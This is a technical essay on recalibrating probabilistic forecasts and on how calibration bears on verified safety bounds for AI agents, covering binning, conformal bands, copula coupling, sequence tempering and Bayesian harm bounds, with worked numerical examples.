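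This is a worst case with a contrived irregular pattern. Temperature scaling can work perfectly under suitable assumptions. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix. The model's logit is a weighted sum t of the inputs. Within each class, t is also normal, with mean m or −m and variance v, so the true log odds given t are 2mt/v, a constant times t. Some temperature therefore removes all the calibration error as long as the model does better than chance, even if its weights are wrong.

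If one class is more common, the true log odds also include a constant term, so the correction needs an offset, as in Platt scaling. In safety applications, harm is far less common than its absence, so temperature scaling alone would generally not be enough, even in this idealized setting.

Histogram binning needs no such assumptions, because all the cases in each of its B bins share one corrected value. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true frequency in every bin differs from the observed one by at most

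√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

where N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their outcomes, coded as 0 and 1. For 10 bins with 1,000 cases each and α = 0.1, the margins are:

| Observed event frequency in the bin | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 percentage points |
| 1% | 2.8 percentage points |
| 0% | 1.7 percentage points |

The margin is smallest where nearly all outcomes are the same, but even then it is large relative to a small probability. A bin with no events in 1,000 cases could still have a true event rate of 1.7%.

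Bins of equal width may contain very few cases, so Gupta and colleagues use part of the calibration set to choose boundaries that put roughly the same number of cases in each bin, and the rest to estimate the frequencies. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(B/n). Isotonic regression also merges forecasts, so the impossibility theorem does not rule out a guarantee for it. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to every parametric method with continuous output.

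They also extend the binning guarantee to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes after calibration but the event probability for each input stays the same. If engineers know how much more or less common each input has become, they can weight the calibration cases accordingly. But the error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If some inputs become twice as common and others half as common, this ratio is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large. Offsetting this increase would take 256 times as many calibration cases. If the weights are unknown, engineers must estimate them, which requires assumptions about how the inputs changed.

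### Why scaling methods look better calibrated than they are

Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing the average forecast with the event frequency in each bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that this measurement never exceeds the true calibration error, which they define as the root-mean-square gap between forecasts and true frequencies. The measurement is often too low because errors within a bin cancel.

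Suppose one bin holds all forecasts between 40% and 60%, with an average of 50%. If the event always follows half of these forecasts and never follows the other half, its frequency in the bin is also 50%, so the measured error is zero even though the true error is about 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show that for any choice of bins and any continuous, one-to-one model, some distribution of the data gives a measured error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

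The effect also shows up in real data but is much smaller. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Histogram binning avoids the problem because its output takes only B values, so researchers can measure the error at each one. But it needs on the order of B/ε² calibration cases to reach an error of ε. Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called scaling-binning, which splits the calibration set into three parts:

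1. Fit a scaling function, such as Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Choose bins that each contain the same number of scaled forecasts from the second part.
3. Replace each scaled forecast with the average scaled forecast of the third-part cases in its bin.

Chance affects the averages less in scaling-binning than in histogram binning, because scaling-binning averages forecasts that already lie close together rather than outcomes that are all 0 or 1. Scaling-binning needs on the order of 1/ε² + B cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01 and B = 100, this is about 10,000 cases, compared with 1,000,000 for histogram binning, if the unknown constants are similar.

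The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best function in the chosen scaling family, plus ε². The proof needs technical assumptions, such as that the functions are smooth and have finitely many parameters. If no function in the family fits well, the result may be poorly calibrated, so the theorem does not conflict with the impossibility result of Gupta and colleagues. But because the output takes finitely many values, an engineer can still measure the error.

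### Recalibration cannot add information

The information lost by merging forecasts affects the risk, which is the expected value of a proper scoring rule. The risk is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, where refinement error is the risk that would remain if each forecast equaled the true frequency among cases with that forecast. Berta and colleagues prove that refinement error is also the lowest risk that any map of the model's output can achieve.

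Take the machine from earlier, where 10% of runs start with a worn part and 10% of those fail. Suppose the model forecasts a 50% chance of failure for runs with a worn part and 0% for the rest. An engineer could recalibrate it in two ways, with these Brier scores:

| Forecasts (worn part, other runs) | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 50%, 0% | 0.0160 | 0.0090 | 0.0250 |
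| Corrected: 10%, 0% | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Merged: 1%, 1% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Both corrections give perfect calibration, but merging the forecasts increases the refinement error. No map of the original forecasts can bring the risk below 0.0090.

Recalibration never reduces refinement error, which is the loss that remains after applying the best possible map to a model's output. Applying a map g and then a further map h is the same as applying a single map to the original output, so the loss cannot be lower than under the best single map. If g is injective, h can undo it, so the refinement error stays the same.

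*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, uses this fact to compare methods by how much they reduce the total risk. Any reduction must come from lower calibration error. The measure also penalizes lost information, whereas ranking by calibration error alone could favor a method that makes the same forecast for every case.

The same reasoning applies to distributions over a quantity. Quantile recalibration with a strictly increasing map loses no information, because the inverse map recovers the original distribution. The simplest form of EMOS keeps only the ensemble's mean and variance, so it issues the same forecast for two ensembles that share these values, even if the members form two separate clusters in one ensemble and not in the other.

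Injective maps therefore preserve all the information in the forecasts but have no distribution-free guarantee. Binning gets its guarantee by merging forecasts, which loses some information, but Kumar and colleagues show that binning the scaled forecasts into many bins raises the Brier score only slightly.

### Bands that contain a calibrated distribution

For a quantity such as temperature, the kinds of calibration form a hierarchy, which Resin and colleagues set out in detail. Auto-calibration is the strongest and implies all the others they consider, but it is very hard to check because a model may rarely produce the same distribution twice.

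Threshold calibration is weaker and considers one threshold at a time, such as 6 °C. Among all days with the same stated probability that the temperature will be at most 6 °C, the fraction of days when it is must equal that probability. This implies marginal calibration, which requires only that the average stated probability of every event match its overall frequency.

Neither probabilistic calibration nor marginal calibration implies the other. The unfocused forecaster was probabilistically but not marginally calibrated. Resin and colleagues describe the reverse case, a forecaster who draws several values from the true distribution and gives each the same probability. On average, the forecasts give every event the right probability. But with ten draws, the outcome falls outside their range 2/11 of the time (about 18%), and each forecast gives this a probability of zero. This forecaster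 is an idealized version of weather ensembles and of neural networks that generate samples of possible outcomes.

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, study which of these kinds of calibration a forecaster can guarantee for new cases. It is easy to be calibrated on data whose outcomes are already known, as isotonic regression is. A conformal predictive system extends this kind of calibration to a new case:

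1. Add the new case to the calibration set with a guessed outcome.
2. Fit the procedure to the enlarged set and record the distribution it gives the new case.
3. Repeat this for every possible outcome. At each threshold, keep the lowest and highest cumulative probabilities.

The result is a band of distribution functions, one for each guessed outcome. One of the guesses is the true outcome, and with that guess the enlarged set contains only real cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case is statistically no different from the rest, so the distribution fitted with the true outcome is calibrated for it. The band is guaranteed to contain this distribution, but the forecaster cannot identify it when issuing the forecast because it depends on the outcome.

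In the earlier example of quantile recalibration with 100 PIT values, the band for the probability that tomorrow's temperature exceeds 12 °C runs from 0 to 1/101, or about 1%. The probabilities from the original model, the step function and the linear version all lie in this band, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The thickness of the band, which is the gap between its upper and lower limits, depends on the procedure and on the kind of calibration it provides:

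| Procedure | Calibration of a distribution in the band | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal version of quantile recalibration | Probabilistic | At most 1/(n + 1) |
| Isotonic distributional regression | Threshold | On average at most 14n^(−1/6) |
| Binning | Auto-calibration | Usually 1/(k + 1), with k calibration cases in the bin |

Allen and colleagues prove that any procedure that is auto-calibrated on every data set must be a form of binning. A bin with 99 calibration cases gives a band one percentage point thick. Narrower bins make the forecasts more specific, but they contain fewer cases, so their bands are thicker.

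Isotonic distributional regression extends isotonic regression from one event to every threshold of a quantity. The bound on the average thickness of its bands is very loose, falling below 1 only for more than 7.5 million cases. The bands are usually much thinner in practice. When Allen and colleagues forecast how long patients would stay in Swiss intensive care units, most bands had a thickness close to zero. But 54 of the 77,312 test forecasts had a thickness of 1, so at some threshold the band allowed every probability from 0 to 1.

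Most users need a single distribution, and Allen and colleagues suggest ways to choose one, such as taking the middle of the band. The chosen distribution differs from the calibrated one by at most the band's thickness at each threshold, but it has no exact calibration guarantee. An error of one percentage point rarely matters for a temperature forecast, but it would matter a great deal for the warehouse robot, because it is 50 times the collision probability of 0.0002 that the robot's model gives at step two.

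### Guarantees for individual inputs

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose intervals have 95% coverage overall but never contain the outcome for patients under 25.

Ideally, the coverage would be 95% for each input. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that any distribution-free method achieving this must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input value that has zero probability on its own. The reason resembles the one for scaling methods. A particular combination of age, symptoms and history may occur only once, and without assumptions, outcomes might behave differently at exactly that combination. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results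 for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

A more modest goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Intervals with 99.5% overall coverage achieve this. They miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most 5%. For groups as small as 1% of cases, the overall coverage must be 99.95%. These intervals can be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

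Engineers can do better by naming the groups in advance, such as wet floors, dry floors and crowded aisles for a robot. Barber and colleagues compute a separate margin of error for each group from its calibration cases. A case that belongs to several groups gets the largest of their margins. This guarantees coverage in every named group that is common enough. The intervals stay close to the shortest of their type if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. The guarantee does not extend to hazards that the engineers did not name.

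Auto-calibration groups cases by their forecast instead of their input, and Allen and colleagues suggest that this can avoid the impossibility results. Grouping by forecast works when a forecaster issues only a few distributions, such as the earlier one with forecasts A, B and C. Quantile recalibration would leave those forecasts unchanged, but an engineer could correct each one separately, using the many outcomes observed for it. A neural network may issue a different distribution for every input, so that each group contains a single case. Engineers can then either merge forecasts into bins or assume that similar forecasts need similar corrections.

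Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, take the second approach. They aim for auto-calibration, which they call distribution calibration. Like quantile recalibration, their method adjusts cumulative probabilities, but the adjustment depends on the forecast. If q is the original cumulative probability, the log odds of the corrected one are

a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c

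With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the forecast stays the same. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, a cumulative probability of 90% becomes 75%, so the chance of an outcome above the original 90% quantile rises from 10% to 25%. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smoothly varying functions, predicts a, b and c from the mean and variance of the original forecast, so the recalibration of each forecast uses outcomes from cases with similar forecasts.

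This lets the method widen some forecasts and narrow others, which a single map for all forecasts cannot do. But the result depends on the smoothness assumption and the three-parameter formula. If the model's errors change abruptly between two similar forecasts, the borrowed outcomes lead to the wrong correction, and one outcome per forecast is too little data to detect the error.

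## Whether a recalibrated model is still one consistent probability model

A verifier has to combine probabilities, for example by adding up the chances of different ways to collide. The result is meaningful only if the recalibrated probabilities all come from one joint distribution.

An engineer can't keep a model consistent by passing every probability in it through the same correction. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a person in the robot's path steps left and a 30% chance that they step right, so the chance that they step aside is 60%. Taking the square root of the odds, as temperature scaling does for two classes with T = 2, turns each 30% into 39.6% and the 60% into 55.1%. The chance of stepping aside should still equal the sum of the chances of stepping left and right, but that sum is now 79.1%.

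Only a map that changes nothing avoids this problem. If exactly one of n equally likely events must happen, a map R that preserves sums and has R(1) = 1 must give each event a probability of 1/n, and any m of them together m/n. R therefore leaves every fraction m/n unchanged, and if it is nondecreasing, it leaves all other probabilities unchanged too. So every useful recalibration method corrects only some of a model's probabilities directly, and the engineer must derive the rest from those.

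### One variable

Quantile recalibration directly corrects only the probabilities of events of the form "the outcome is at most y". Each of these events contains the ones with a lower y, so their probabilities are coherent if they rise from 0 to 1 without falling as y increases. Any nondecreasing map R with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1 preserves this property, apart from a technical condition at jumps. All other probabilities follow by subtraction. In the earlier temperature forecast, where 4.5 °C was the median and 7.1 °C the 90% quantile, the corrected probability of a temperature between them is R(0.9) − R(0.5). EMOS is also coherent for one variable, because its output is always a distribution from the chosen family.

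The corrected distribution may still lack a density. With 100 PIT values, the empirical step function puts a probability of 1% on each of 100 exact temperatures and nothing in between. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, point out that such a map gives no well-defined density because it is not differentiable. A verifier that needs only interval probabilities can still use the distribution, but one that updates on new data using likelihoods can use it only after the map is smoothed.

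Fitting a separate correction for each threshold can produce incoherent probabilities. One fitted curve might give a 70% chance of at most 6 °C, and another a 68% chance of at most 7 °C. Wessel and Allen avoid this problem while still correcting different ranges differently. They divide the outcomes into intervals and apply quantile recalibration within each. Then they multiply each interval's probability by a fitted constant and divide by the sum of these products. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of frost, and the constants are 2 for frost and 1 for everything else, the corrected chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18%. They prove that the result is always a valid, continuous distribution.

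### Several classes

Temperature scaling always gives class probabilities that add up to 1, but the outputs of isotonic maps fitted separately to each class usually need rescaling. Suppose the maps turn the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.6, 0.3, 0.25), which adds up to 1.15. Dividing by the sum gives (0.52, 0.26, 0.22), and none of these numbers equals the event frequency estimated for its class from the calibration set.

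If the third class is a collision, the division lowers its probability from 25% to 22% for no reason connected with collisions. An engineer can instead keep the fitted 25% and scale the other two classes to fill the remaining 75%, which gives the equally coherent distribution (0.50, 0.25, 0.25).

The result of temperature scaling depends on how finely the engineer divides the classes. With T = 2, a collision probability of 2% becomes 12.5% if "collision" is a single class. If the model instead splits it into collisions with a person and collisions with a shelf, at 1% each, their total after scaling is 16.8%. Each version is coherent, but a proof that uses both has two probabilities for the same event. The engineer should fix the list of classes before scaling, then add the scaled class probabilities to get those of broader events.

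### Several variables

Suppose the robot crashes only if the floor is slippery and a person steps in front of it, and the corrected forecasts give each of these a 10% chance. The probability that both happen is 1% if they are independent, 0 if they never coincide, and 10% if they always coincide. The corrected distributions of the individual variables fit all three cases. A verifier can still use 10% as a worst-case bound, but it has no single model to analyze.

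Checking each variable's calibration separately does not reveal errors in how the variables depend on each other. Chung, Char and Schneider (2024), in *Sampling-based Multi-dimensional Recalibration*, show a model of two variables that both look perfectly calibrated because their marginal distributions are accurate, although the model gives them the opposite correlation to the real one. They also note that applying quantile recalibration to each variable separately and then sampling makes the variables independent, and that Malik and colleagues did this in 2019 in work on reinforcement learning with learned models.

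Statisticians describe a joint distribution by its margins and its copula, which specifies how the variables' quantile levels vary together. A repair has to supply a copula for the corrected margins. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, take it from the original weather ensemble:

1. Correct the distribution of each variable separately, for example with EMOS.
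2. Take as many values from each corrected distribution as the ensemble has members. These can be evenly spaced quantiles or random draws.
3. Rank the members of the original ensemble separately for each variable.
4. Give each member the corrected value with the same rank.

In the following example with three members, the corrected forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2 °C and means of 5 °C in Berlin and 4 °C in Hamburg. The new values are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of these distributions.

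| Member | Original Berlin, Hamburg (°C) | Ranks | Corrected Berlin, Hamburg (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 3.7, 4.0 |
| B | 6, 5 | 3, 3 | 6.3, 5.3 |
| C | 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 5.0, 2.7 |

Schefzik and colleagues illustrate the method with a real 50-member forecast of temperature and pressure in the same two cities. In the original ensemble, the two temperatures rise together, and pressure tends to be lower where temperature is higher. Correcting each variable separately removes the systematic errors but also removes these relationships. The reordering restores the relationships without changing the margins. It also needs almost no computation, which matters because a full weather forecast can involve 900 million variables.

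The Schaake shuffle takes the ranks from past observations instead. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) treats both methods as ways to choose a copula for a finite set of values. In the version that *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) describes, the forecaster picks one random date from an archive for each value, ranks the observations from those dates separately for each variable, and arranges the corrected values in the same order. If the three chosen dates had the same ranking in Berlin and Hamburg, the corrected pairs would be (3.7, 2.7), (5.0, 4.0) and (6.3, 5.3).

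The margins are the same as in the table, but the joint probabilities differ. The chance that both cities are colder than 3.8 °C is zero with the ensemble's ranks and one in three with the archive's. The ensemble's ranks reflect the current weather, but are useful only if the weather model represents the dependence between the cities well. Ranks from random archive dates reflect the real dependence only as an average over many weather situations. Some variants therefore pick dates whose forecasts were similar to the current one, or adjust the ensemble's ranks using its past errors.

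Both methods produce a coherent model, which is a list of equally likely scenarios. But with 50 scenarios, no event can have a probability between 0 and 2%. Representing the warehouse robot's collision probability of 0.0002 at step two would take at least 5,000 scenarios.

### Correcting all variables jointly

Several recent methods correct the joint distribution itself. Chung and colleagues use highest density regions. The 50% region, for example, is the smallest region that has a 50% probability under the model. If these regions contain only 30% of the outcomes in the calibration set, the method draws many samples from the model for a new case and resamples them so that about 30% come from inside the region and 70% from outside. It does the same at all levels.

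Each sample contains a value for every variable, so any dependence in the original model carries over to the recalibrated one. But if the model treats the variables as independent, reweighting its regions can't add the missing correlation. Chung and colleagues therefore first adjust the mean, spread and correlation using errors on held-out data.

Across five benchmark datasets and three models of the plasma in a fusion device, the joint correction had the best energy score (a proper scoring rule for several variables at once) in six of the eight cases. The uncorrected model scored better in the other two, both fusion models. In a simulated store stocking three products, the total loss was 865 with the joint correction, 911 with separate corrections and 917 with none.

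Dheur and Ben Taieb's method gives an explicit joint density instead of samples. It applies to normalizing flows, which are models that turn a simple random vector Z, usually standard normal, into an outcome through an invertible function. The correction works as follows:

1. Apply the inverse function to each outcome in the calibration set, to find the vector Z that would have produced it.
2. Compare the lengths of these vectors with the lengths expected of standard normal vectors.
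3. Stretch or shrink new vectors so that their lengths follow the observed distribution, while keeping their directions.

With two variables, half of standard normal vectors are shorter than 1.18. If half of the vectors from the calibration set are shorter than 1.5, the method stretches a vector of length 1.18 to 1.5. The corrected model is still an invertible function of a normal vector, so it has one joint density as long as the stretching is smooth. With one variable and suitable choices of Z and length, the method reduces to quantile recalibration.

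On an image model with 196,608 output variables, the correction reduced the calibration error of these lengths from 0.47 to 0.009, where 0.5 is the maximum. But the method applies the same stretch in every direction. If the model is too confident about one variable and not confident enough about another, the lengths could be well calibrated even though both marginal distributions are wrong.

In *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings*, Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) keep the PIT values of all the variables in a calibration case together as a vector. If a case had PIT values of 0.9 and 0.8, the 90% quantile of the new case's predictive distribution for the first variable and the 80% quantile for the second form one scenario. Repeating this for the calibration cases most similar to the new one corrects both the margins and the dependence between variables. This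 gives only one scenario per similar case, so Kock and colleagues also fit a normalizing flow to the PIT vectors, which can generate any number of scenarios.

Kock and colleagues applied the simple version of their method to a neural network that forecast five exchange rates against the dollar as if they were independent. Because the euro and the pound tend to move together strongly, the network's implied forecast for the euro against the pound was too uncertain. The correction narrowed that forecast without using the euro-pound rate directly. In a safety setting, the same mistake could instead understate risk, because treating two hazards that tend to occur together as independent underestimates the probability that both occur. Kock and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their method needs more work.

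### Sequences and longer horizons

No rule of probability links a transition model's distributions for different states and actions, so an engineer can correct each one separately. As long as each corrected distribution is valid, multiplying the corrected probabilities along each sequence gives one coherent model of all sequences.

As in the earlier robot example, the forecasts can become inconsistent when the engineer also corrects longer forecasts separately. Suppose the corrected transition model gives a 5% chance of a violation at each step. The chance of a violation within two steps is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A separate recalibration of the two-step forecasts might instead give 15%, which no model with a 5% risk at each step can produce.

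A model whose risk rises over time could give a 5% risk of violation within one step and 15% within two. If there is no violation at the first step, the risk at the second would have to be (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 10.5%. The disagreement may therefore indicate that the state leaves out something important, such as a fault that gets worse with time. But if the separate correction gave a two-step risk of 4%, no model could match both figures, because every violation within one step is also a violation within two.

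A sensible approach is to compute all longer forecasts from the corrected one-step model and test that model against outcomes over the same longer horizons. If the test fails, the engineer can add the missing information to the state and refit. Another option is copula coupling, which can join separately corrected forecasts for different times into whole trajectories. A verifier can count the violations among these trajectories, but cannot use them to get probabilities for actions that the simulations did not include.

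Temperature scaling gives a valid distribution whether it is applied to each step of a sequence or to the whole sequence, but the two distributions usually differ. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate this with a toy language model that produces two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 if the first was 0, and 0.51 if the first was 1.

The following results use these probabilities, with entropy in natural units:

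| Temperature | Entropy, tempering each step | Entropy, tempering the whole sequence | Probability of "00", each step | Probability of "00", whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.074 | 1.074 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | 1.053 | 0.898 | 0.480 | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 1.077 | 0.024 | 0.401 | 0.997 |

Lowering the temperature can make a sequence less predictable when each step is tempered separately, which doesn't happen when the whole sequence is tempered together. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, lowering the per-step temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the sequence's entropy, because a first token of 1 becomes more likely and the second token is much less predictable after a 1. (Their verbal explanation swaps the two tokens, but the effect is real.) Conversely, raising the temperature can make each step less confident but the whole sequence more predictable.

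Tempering the whole sequence requires a sum over all possible sequences, which is infeasible for long ones. It also makes the probabilities of early tokens depend on the sequence's length. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability that the first token is 0 is 48% if the sequence ends there, but 64% if a second token follows. Tempering each step avoids this inconsistency and keeps the model a transition model, so it suits a verifier better.

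### Whether a coherent forecaster may recalibrate

Bayesian statisticians have debated a deeper objection, that a coherent forecaster has no consistent way to recalibrate. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. If events forecast at 70% keep happening only half the time, the forecaster is observing something they had considered impossible. They can't coherently switch to 50%, because 70% is already their probability given everything they have seen. Dawid considered this damaging for the theory of coherence, since a sensible person would respond to such a record.

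Joseph Kadane and Sarah Lichtenstein pointed out in the same year that the result depends on feedback. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if they consider the events independent. Suppose a batch of 1,000 parts is equally likely to be good, with a 10% failure rate, or bad, with a 30% failure rate. The right forecast for each part is a 20% chance of failure. But the forecaster knows the actual rate will be close to 10% or 30%, so they expect to look miscalibrated.

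In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used such connections between events to criticize recalibration. If the batch is bad, about 30% of the parts with 20% forecasts fail, and a recalibration map would raise all future 20% forecasts to 30%. This would be wrong for a new batch, because the 1,000 outcomes together give only one observation of whether a batch is good. Seidenfeld also argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, because each is almost certain of being calibrated.

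These arguments don't rule out post-hoc recalibration, because an engineer's probabilities can differ from the model's. An engineer can believe that an event has a 50% chance when the model's forecast is 70% without being inconsistent, just as a doctor can discount an unreliable test. But the correction is then part of the engineer's own joint model of forecasts and outcomes, which has to account for how the calibration cases are related. The corrected numbers are no longer the original model's Bayesian probabilities, so proofs about those probabilities may not apply to them.

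### Harm bounds that assume an exact posterior

This matters for *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which uses competing theories of the world to derive upper bounds on the probability of harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. The bounds rely on a theory that is both plausible and cautious.

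For independent data from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Let p and h be these two probabilities for the true theory, and p′ and h′ those for the chosen one. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability,

p h ≤ p′ h′ ≤ p h′

so h ≤ h′, and the true risk is at most the risk under the chosen theory. The true theory eventually reaches first place, but the result does not specify when.

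This argument uses only the order of the posterior probabilities. Temperature scaling preserves the order, so the bound survives it at any positive temperature.

For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues keep a set of theories and use the highest harm probability among them as the bound. A theory stays in the set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on exact Bayesian updating, under which the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

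Suppose three theories give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 30%, and α is 0.05:

| Posterior | Probabilities of the three theories | Theories kept | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | First two | 2% |
| Tempered with T = 2 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 | All three | 30% |
| Tempered with T = 0.5 | 0.992, 0.008, 0.0005 | First only | 0.1% |

If the second theory is true, the bound at T = 0.5 is 20 times too low. A temperature above 1 cannot cause this failure. It brings the probabilities of more likely theories closer to those of less likely ones, so each theory's share of the combined total can only grow. The set keeps all its members and may gain more, so the guarantee still holds, though the bound may become too high to be useful.

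Recalibrating the harm probabilities instead of the posterior is riskier. The bound still holds if the correction never lowers them, but an isotonic fit on data without any harm would set them all to zero, which would make the bound zero too. Recalibrating the theories' predictions of the data is also riskier, because it can turn the true theory into a false one, and the proofs require the true theory to be in the set.

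A coherent repair is to add the corrected versions as new theories, for example one for each of ten temperatures, and weight them by Bayes' rule. If each theory's prior is split equally among its ten versions, α has to be ten times smaller to give the same confidence. The set then keeps more theories, which makes the bound more conservative.

Bengio and colleagues tested their safeguard using an exact posterior. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a bound that holds with 90% probability needs an α below about 0.0001. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost all actions. At larger values, it allowed more actions but often underestimated the danger of the riskiest ones. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of a learned posterior as an open problem.

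### What a verifier can use

A verifier can use some corrected models directly, while others need a repair first:

| Corrected object | Usable as it stands? | Condition or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of one variable, from quantile recalibration or EMOS | Yes | Smooth the map if the verifier needs a density |
| Class probabilities from temperature scaling | Yes | Fix the list of classes in advance |
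| Class probabilities from separate isotonic maps | No | Keep the harm probability and rescale the rest |
| Separately corrected variables | Only for worst-case bounds | Add a copula or correct the variables jointly |
| Scenarios from copula coupling or resampling | Yes | Generate enough to represent rare events |
| Transition model corrected at each step | Yes | Compute longer forecasts from it |
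| Separately corrected horizons | No | Use them to test the one-step model |
| Tempered posterior in Bengio and colleagues' bound for dependent data | Only if T is at least 1 | Otherwise, add corrected versions as new theories |

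## What calibration implies for a verified safety bound

Suppose an engineer has recalibrated a transition model at each step, and the model is now both coherent and calibrated. A verifier uses it to prove that a policy has at most a 2% chance of causing harm within 100 steps. This proof does not guarantee that the real chance is about 2% or less. The theorem from reinforcement learning that seems to support that conclusion applies to average rewards, not to the whole runs that a safety bound covers.

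### The theorem of Malik and colleagues

A model-based reinforcement learning agent learns a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and uses it to plan for the most reward. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such planning needs calibrated probabilities. In their example, a good state is worth 1 and a bad state −1. If an action leads to the good state 80% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6. A model that estimates this probability at 60% predicts a reward of only 0.2, so the agent may choose a worse action.

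For discrete states, they call a transition model calibrated if each next state follows in a fraction p of the cases where the model gives it probability p. Their Lemma 1 is that a calibrated model's average prediction of any function G of the next state equals the real average of G. To prove this, they group the cases by the probability the model gives to a particular next state. Within each group, that probability equals the state's frequency, so the average probability over all groups equals the state's overall frequency. Multiplying by the value of G at that state and adding up over the possible next states gives the lemma. The argument uses only marginal calibration.

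Theorem 1 extends this to policies. A policy's value in a state is the expected total reward from then on, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Malik and colleagues average this value over the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. They conclude that a policy has the same average value under the true dynamics and under any calibrated dynamics.

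The proof, in their appendix, defines calibration over the cases that arise when the policy itself runs for a long time. States come from its stationary distribution, actions from the policy, and next states from the true dynamics. The value is then

V(π) = E[R(s)] + γ E[V(s′)]

where R(s) is the reward in the current state and V(s′) is the value of the next one. Malik and colleagues replace the true dynamics with the model in the last term, and Lemma 1 shows that its average stays the same. But V is still the true value function, so they have replaced the dynamics for only one step.

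This gap can be closed. The model's average probability for each next state equals that state's real frequency, so a simulated run that starts from the stationary distribution stays in it. The expected reward per step is therefore the same in the model and in reality, and so is the value, V(π) = E[R(s)] / (1 − γ).

The repaired proof depends only on the average reward per step, which also shows how limited the theorem is. If each harm has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a model calibrated over a policy gets that policy's long-run rate of harm right. Another policy visits the states in different proportions, so the model's errors may no longer cancel.

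The chance of ever reaching a bad state is not an average reward per step. Suppose an engineer adds a flag to the state that switches on at the first harm and stays on, to try to make it one. If harm is bound to happen eventually, the flag is always on in the stationary distribution, so calibration over that distribution places no constraint on the steps before the first harm.

For continuous states, Malik and colleagues use quantile recalibration. This does not ensure marginal calibration (the "unfocused" forecaster is a counterexample), so even Lemma 1 can fail.

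### A policy that leaves the data behind

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. Each step on route A has a 0.02 probability of harm, and route B is harmless. In the calibration set, 5% of the steps are on route A, so the overall rate of harm per step is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. A model that gives every step a harm probability of 0.001 is coherent and calibrated on these data.

The model's risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% for every policy, but the true risk varies:

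| Policy | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a route at random at each step, with a 5% chance of A | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Choose a route at random for the whole run, with a 5% chance of A | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Always take route A | 9.5% | 87% |

All three policies use the same calibrated model, but the risk computed from it is correct only for the first. If the robot keeps to one route throughout each run, the harms are concentrated in a few runs, so the computed chance of at least one harm is too high. If the robot always takes route A, the true risk is nine times the computed risk.

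More data in the same proportions would not reveal the problem, because the observed frequency would still match the forecast of 0.001. Recalibration cannot separate the routes either, since it applies the same correction to equal forecasts. A model calibrated for every possible mix of states and actions would have to be exactly right for each state-action pair.

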